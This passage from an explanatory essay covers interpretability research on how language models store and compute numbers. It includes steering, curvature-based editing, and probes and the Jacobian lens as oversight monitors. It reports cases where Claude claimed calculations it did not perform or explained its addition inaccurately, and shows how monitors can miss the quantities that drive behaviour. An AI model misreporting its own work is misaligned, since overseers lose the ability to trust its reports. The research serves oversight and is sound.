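Here u is the direction, and α sets the size and sign of the shift. The shift was applied in five neighbouring layers and at up to four tokens around the name. The table shows the answers to "In what year was Karl Popper born?" for two of the directions, with α scaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Shift α | Direction that best predicts birth years | Fifth direction |
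|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1815 | 1880 |
| −0.4 | 1619 | 1882 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0.4 | 1932 | 1957 |
| 0.6 | 1932 | 1968 |
| 1 | 1941 | 2012 |

Along the fifth direction, the year never moves the wrong way, but it changes in jumps, and several values of α often give the same year. The direction that best predicts birth years is less reliable for changing them. For the population of the German town of Zittau, the model's answers jumped from 40,000 to figures such as 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion, which Heinzerling and Inui connect to the populations of China and the world.

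The rank correlation between the shift and the answer, measured on 100 new people or places per property, averaged 0.84 for birth years, 0.88 for elevation and 0.65 for population. A correlation of 1 means the answer always rises with the shift. Elevation had the highest correlation of these three, although it was the hardest of the six properties to predict from the activations, with an R² of 0.43. How accurately a probe predicts a quantity is therefore a poor guide to how well editing can control it.

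The shifts had large side effects. Moving the model's representation of a person along a birth-year direction also changed its answer about their year of death, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of this is reasonable, because people born later tend to die later. But across all properties, the correlation averaged 0.58 for unrelated questions and 0.85 for the intended one. In Llama 2 7B, the two averages were closer, at 0.53 and 0.65. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that this smaller model may use shared directions for "small" and "large", which it then converts into years, metres or inhabitants depending on the question.

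These results make the accounts less distinct, because a lookup can feed a general procedure. The model must have memorized Popper's birth year, yet later layers process it as a quantity and can produce birth years that the training text presumably never gives for him. The jumps suggest that this procedure favours certain years, but the experiment doesn't show whether feedforward layers or attention carry it out.

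### Editing activations and editing weights

Shifting an activation and editing a weight test different things. Heinzerling and Inui changed the residual stream while the model processed one question and left its weights alone. Without the shift, the model would again give 1902 as Popper's birth year, and shifting the activation for Popper could not change its answer about Einstein. The side effects of such a shift are changes in what the model says about the same person or place. Steering a sum with Fourier probes also changes only one calculation and leaves the weights as they were.

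A weight edit persists and affects every prompt that uses the changed weights, so its side effects can show which facts or sums share those weights. An activation edit shows only what later layers do with a particular input.

The two methods could be combined. ROME finds a new output m and then changes the weights to produce it, so an editor could choose m by shifting the layer's output along a known direction. To change the answer to 27 + 48 from 75 to 76, the shift would move the output from the position for 5 to the position for 6 on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10. If the edit also changed the answer to 37 + 18 from 55 to 56 but left 21 + 13 at 34, this would be evidence for a component specific to the last digits 7 and 8 or to sums ending in 5. Testing 21 + 14, whose sum also ends in 5 but whose last digits are different, would help to separate these possibilities.

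### Removing weights that few inputs use

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, edited weights on a much larger scale. They removed many weight directions at once from OLMo-2 7B and compared how much different abilities suffered. They chose the directions by curvature, a measure of how sharply the loss rises when the weights move. If d is a direction in the space of weights, then near the end of training

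loss(w + εd) ≈ loss(w) + ½ε² dᵀHd

H is the same kind of matrix as in influence functions, and dᵀHd is the curvature along d. When this curvature is large, even a small step along d makes the model much worse.

Averaging curvature over many examples suggests looking for memorization in flat directions, although earlier studies had found that individual memorized examples have high curvature. Reciting a passage word for word depends on exact weights, so a small change can ruin the recitation. But if a direction has a curvature of 100 for one passage in 1,000 and no effect on the rest, its average curvature is only 0.1. A direction that every example uses, with a curvature of just 1, has an average of 1, ten times higher. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* explains that a direction that is flat on average affects the loss on very few examples.

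The full matrix H is far too large to compute for a language model, so the team used an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix W, it needs only two sets of statistics, which the team collected from about 20 million tokens. One describes how the inputs to W vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its output vary together. Each yields a set of directions, qⱼ for inputs and pᵢ for outputs, with strengths μⱼ and λᵢ. The matrix can then be written as

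W = Σ cᵢⱼ pᵢ qⱼᵀ

where the component pᵢqⱼᵀ has an approximate curvature of λᵢμⱼ. The team kept the components with the highest curvature until they accounted for 60% of the total and set the rest to zero. They did this to the gate and up matrices in feedforward layers 23 to 25, so the edit changed what the neurons read but not the vectors they write.

The procedure doesn't require knowing which passages or facts the model has memorized, although the team used memorized passages to choose which layers to edit. The table shows how much of its original performance the model kept.

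| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text in general, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8. But on a set of difficult exam questions, accuracy in mathematics fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while accuracy in computer science stayed at about 26%.

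One arithmetic word problem shows how narrow the damage could be. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both the original and the edited model correctly calculated 80 for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, then set up the sum 20 + 80 + 160. The original model gave the correct total, 260, but the edited one gave 220. The wrong total differs from the correct one only in the tens digit, like many of the errors that Levy and Geva found in unedited models, though one example can't establish a pattern.

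Arithmetic thus seems to resemble recitation more than reasoning, which appears to support the lookup account. The model's activations also suggest this, since they aligned with the low-curvature directions more on two-digit sums than on ordinary text. Rarely mentioned facts were also more fragile than common ones. Accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on countries' largest cities barely changed. However, the team's ranking of these relations only approximates how often they occur in OLMo-2's training text.

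Merullo and colleagues point out, however, that memorized sums and narrow, precise machinery for calculation would look alike in this experiment. Average curvature reflects how many examples use a direction and how much each depends on it. Suppose ten examples in 1,000 require addition, and a component that adds any two numbers has a curvature of 10 on each of them. Its average curvature is 0.1, the same as for the single memorized passage above, so the edit would remove both. The 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B show that machinery for addition can be this specialised.

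Averaging the curvature over sums rather than general text might separate lookup entries from a component that adds on circles. An entry for 27 + 48 would matter for only one of the 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100, and an entry for the last digits 7 and 8 would matter for 100 of them. A component that adds on circles would matter for nearly all 10,000, so it should have high curvature and remain after the flat directions are removed.

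## What it means for oversight

The curvature edit damaged OLMo-2's arithmetic, but it is unclear whether it removed memorized sums or specialized mechanisms for addition. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on a model's figures, because it determines how many answers they need to check.

### How many sums to check

Suppose an accountant wants to know whether a model can add numbers below 100. If the model has a separate entry for each pair, the accountant has to test all 10,000 pairs. If the model combines a table for the last digit with a rough estimate of the sum's size, 100 well-chosen sums would test every entry in the table. The accountant would also have to test the size estimate, but could use sums spread across the range.

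The difference is just as large if the accountant picks sums at random. Suppose one entry is wrong. In the table of pairs, it affects one sum in 10,000, and 300 random sums would miss it 97% of the time. In the last-digit table, it affects one sum in 100, and 300 random sums would miss it only 5% of the time. (A single bad entry in the table of pairs also does less harm, but a model that had memorized its sums would probably have many bad entries, mostly for rare pairs.)

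Errors are also more informative when different sums share a mechanism. If a wrong answer to 27 + 48 comes from the entry for 7 and 8, the accountant knows to recheck every earlier sum with those last digits.

Rare numbers need a different test. Suppose 487 seldom occurs in the training text. A model that stores whole sums might have an entry for 487 + 100 but none for 487 + 316, so a full check would have to pair 487 with every other number. For a model that applies a rule, the main risk is an imprecise vector for 487, which sums with a few different partners would probably reveal. Testing each number below 1,000 with five partners takes 5,000 sums, compared with a million for all pairs. The same test is useful for a model with a last-digit table, because it also has to read the 7 from the vector for 487.

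A model that adds reliably may still add the wrong numbers. The 2026 review *Numeracy in Large Language Models* describes a 2024 benchmark in which changing only the values in a word problem could significantly lower accuracy. Adding irrelevant numbers lowered it by up to 65% in some models. The review attributes these failures to memorized solution templates. Whatever the cause, tests on bare sums would not have predicted them.

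### Claude's explanation of its own addition

A model's explanation of how it adds can be wrong, though asking for one is much easier than tracing the model's circuits. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its answer to 36 + 59 by describing the standard method of carrying the 1. The circuit researchers traced instead combines a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of its last digit. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people write, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such guidance.

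The two methods would fail on different sums. A model that failed to carry would answer 85 to 36 + 59 but would get 32 + 45 right, because that sum has no carry. An error in the size estimate could make either answer wrong by ten. Someone who believed Claude's explanation might therefore check mainly sums with carries and miss errors in the others.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model produces its explanation in a separate computation, after it has given the answer. Nothing guarantees that this computation uses the representation that led to the answer, and the paper argues that transcripts alone can't show whether it does. If an explanation leaves out something that influenced the answer, the model may not have used that information when writing the explanation, or it may have used it without naming it.

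Claude may have had no access to how it added, so its explanation is not evidence of deception. The explanation also doesn't show that all written reasoning is false. When Claude worked through the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found features for an intermediate step, the square root of 64. But when asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. Their method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so failing to find a trace is weaker evidence than finding the two paths for addition.

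A model's explanations can also be useful without describing its mechanism. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a second model could better predict a model's behaviour after reading its explanations. Predictions improved by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether models can learn to describe their internal mechanisms faithfully.

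### Why a model ranked 9.11 above 9.8

In 2024 the research lab Transluce investigated why Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. It used a tool that groups a model's most active neurons by topic, and traced the mistake to neurons associated with dates and Bible verses. 9.11 comes after 9.8 in both, because September 11 follows September 8 and verse 11 follows verse 8. When Transluce suppressed these neurons, the model gave the correct answer.

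In a comment on *Introducing Transluce*, the founders' announcement of the lab, a user described fixing a similar mistake with the tool. Llama had counted no r's in "berry". The active neurons included a group related to Indian cities and the rupee, which is abbreviated as "Rs". When the user suppressed that group, Llama counted two. This is a single informal example, but it also suggests that associations from an unrelated subject can interfere with a simple task.

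*Numeracy in Large Language Models* attributes this kind of decimal error to the tokenizer, which often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11". A model that compared only the last tokens would rank 11 above 8. This is compatible with Transluce's explanation, since dates and verses also require comparing 11 with 8 as whole numbers.

A follow-up study, *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025), shows that neither explanation is complete. Sandoval asked the same Llama model about five pairs of decimals. In every pair, comparing the digits after the point as whole numbers gives the wrong answer. With a question-and-answer prompt, the model got 9.8 versus 9.11 and 10.9 versus 10.11 wrong. But it correctly ranked 8.7 above 8.12, 7.9 above 7.85 and 3.4 above 3.25, so it does not always compare the last tokens. Something about particular numbers must also matter, perhaps the familiarity of 9.11 as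 a date.

The answer also depended on the prompt's wording, and the model got the 9.8 question right when the prompt ended in "Answer:" without the question-and-answer layout. Sandoval corrected a failed run by copying in the output of layer 10's attention heads from this successful one. Copying only the output of layer 10's feedforward layer did not correct the answer. This is compatible with Transluce's result, because copying one feedforward layer's output is a different intervention from suppressing selected neurons.

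The paper calls the repair perfect because it succeeded in all 1,000 trials. But the model always chose its most probable token, so repeating one prompt adds almost no evidence. Of the two pairs that the model got wrong, the repair worked only on 9.8 and 9.11. For 10.9 and 10.11, the model's answer was unclear even with the simpler prompt, so there was no clearly correct run to copy from. An overseer who tested the repair only on the original question would have greatly overestimated how well it works.

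### Tracing wrong answers to layers

Transluce and Sandoval each started from one wrong answer. With a probe that works across many numbers and layers, researchers could follow a calculation more systematically. In tests on natural text, Štefánik and colleagues found that a sinusoidal probe trained on one layer of Llama 3.2 1B could usually decode numbers from other layers, except the first and last.

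They then trained probes to read the correct result of a calculation from each layer of Llama 3.2 3B. The table compares the probes' readings with the model's answers.

| Operation | Model's accuracy | Wrong answers where some layer held the right result | Correct answers where no layer's probe found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 99.8% | 56.8% | 0.03% |
| Multiplication | 90.4% | 26.3% | 26.1% |
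| Division | 5.9% | 94.4% | 5.9% |

The model seems to reach many correct results internally and then lose them. In more than 10% of division cases, for example, the fifth layer disrupted a result that was readable one layer earlier. But the subtraction figure is based on very few errors, and the probes get a chance at the right result in every layer, so some of their matches may be luck. An overseer who doesn't know the answer also can't tell which layer's result is correct.

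The multiplication figures show how hard it would be to use these probes as an alarm for wrong answers. An alarm that went off whenever no layer's probe agreed with the model's answer would go off for 26.1% of correct answers, or about 24% of all multiplications. Only 9.6% of the answers are wrong, so even if the alarm caught every one of them, about seven in ten alarms would be false.

Štefánik and colleagues also tried removing layers that seemed to cause errors, one at a time. They tested three layers for multiplication and three for division. Only one of the multiplication removals improved accuracy, from 90.4% to 92.9%, but all three division removals reduced errors, by 27% to 64%. This supports the diagnosis, but the team doubts that the method is generally applicable, and a layer that harms division may be essential for other tasks.

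In another experiment, the researchers steered activations towards the sinusoidal pattern for the right result. This corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors in the models tested. The method requires knowing the right result in advance, so it can help to locate a fault but can't correct answers in ordinary use.

### Probes as monitors of amounts and counts

A monitor could be useful even if it can't detect wrong sums. Suppose an AI agent is allowed to approve payments of up to $10,000. A probe could estimate the amount the agent is processing and alert a person when the estimate exceeds the limit.

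The probe would have to work on the documents the agent reads. Yuchi and colleagues found that their magnitude probe for Mistral-7B had a median error of about 2.3% on artificial questions but 19% on scientific papers. At a median error of 19%, half the readings for a $10,000 payment would be off by more than $1,900. When two numbers were within about 15% of each other, comparing their probed magnitudes was no better than guessing.

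A change of notation can also make a probe less accurate. When Yuchi and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary numerals and tested it on scientific notation, its R² fell to 0.56. When they trained on scientific notation and tested on ordinary numerals, it fell to 0.34. Training on both notations solved this, but only for the artificial prompts. A monitor's designers therefore need to anticipate the formats it will be used on, or at least detect when a new one appears.

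Large amounts are also harder to read from a model because they take up several tokens. In news articles, Štefánik and colleagues could read the second-to-last token of a number from Llama 3.2 1B's representation of the last one with 99% accuracy. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens, which start at a billion, and was close to zero for the fifth token back. A general-purpose probe, the tuned lens, found much less of this information, so when a probe fails to find a number, the model may still represent it.

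A quantity that can be read accurately from a model may not control its behaviour, as the base-conversion experiments showed. Tests on newer Claude models clearly show the same problem.

### Reported counts and working counts in newer models

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. The tool estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. For each layer, it averages how small changes in the residual stream h affect the final layer, which gives a matrix J. It then scores every token in the vocabulary:

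scores = W · norm(Jh)

Here W is the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores. The lens needs no training on labelled numbers, unlike a probe.

The team used the lens on Claude Opus 4.5 as it processed "( 4 + 17 ) \* 2 + 7 =". The intermediate results 21 and 42 reached the top of the ranking in successive layers, followed by the answer, 49. The lens can also reveal a calculation that never appears in the output. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to think about 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, it copied the sentence while the lens showed "nine" and then "seven".

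The lens is less reliable for quantities that the model uses without being asked about them. The team gave Claude passages with a fixed line width and either had it continue the text or asked how long the lines were. When Claude continued a passage, it broke its lines in about the right place, but the lens showed almost no numbers. Numbers did appear when Claude had to report the length, which it gave as 46 for one passage.

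The team then replaced the lens directions for counts in the forties with those for the sixties. Claude's reported length changed from 46 to 65, but its line breaks stayed where they were. Across 11 passages, the swaps reliably changed the reported length but not the line breaks. A monitor that read the reported count could therefore be accurate and still miss a change in the count that determines where the lines end, and correcting the reported count would not correct the line breaks.

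The lens also has trouble with numbers in general. It covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so it may miss larger numbers. Swaps between the directions for number words changed the results of later calculations less reliably than swaps between the directions for countries. The paper suggests that the model may process small numbers elsewhere, or that the lens directions may not match how the model encodes numbers.

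*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, reports an independent replication of the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. The reviewer found the ordered steps in arithmetic particularly convincing but expects the lens to miss important information and produce many false positives in audits. The reviewer recommends using the lens mainly to generate hypotheses.

Most of the other evidence comes from older or smaller models. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024, the studies of 9.11 used a single Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and Štefánik and colleagues left out models above 30 billion. So it is unclear how well their probes would work on the strongest current systems.

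### When checking the answer is enough

A sceptic could reply that an overseer can recompute a sum or have the model use a calculator without knowing whether the model uses a table or a rule. Some of the weaknesses are also easy to reduce. The models that Yuchi and colleagues tested compared numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy, and GPT-4.1 scored 94% on mixed notation. Fine-tuning raised the average score of seven smaller models on mixed notation from 57% to 92%.

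This reply seems right for ordinary bookkeeping. None of these studies shows that a probe detects wrong sums better than recomputing them, and the estimated false-alarm rate for multiplication suggests that a probe would do worse. Recomputing a cosine would also expose a wrong answer that Claude had made up, without tracing Claude's features.

A calculator depends on the model to supply the right numbers and choose the right operation. If the model takes an irrelevant figure from an invoice, the total will be wrong even though the calculator's arithmetic is correct. The overseer can catch this only by extracting the figures independently.

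Other quantities never appear in the output. An agent that compares a payment with its limit may write only "approved", and it could reach that decision by comparing the amounts correctly, misreading one of them or recognising a familiar supplier. The overseer can vary the amount and the supplier separately to see which changes the decision. If the agent compares amounts by a general rule, the overseer could learn about many other payments from a few tests just above and below the limit, but would have to test far more combinations if the agent's response depends on particular amounts or suppliers.
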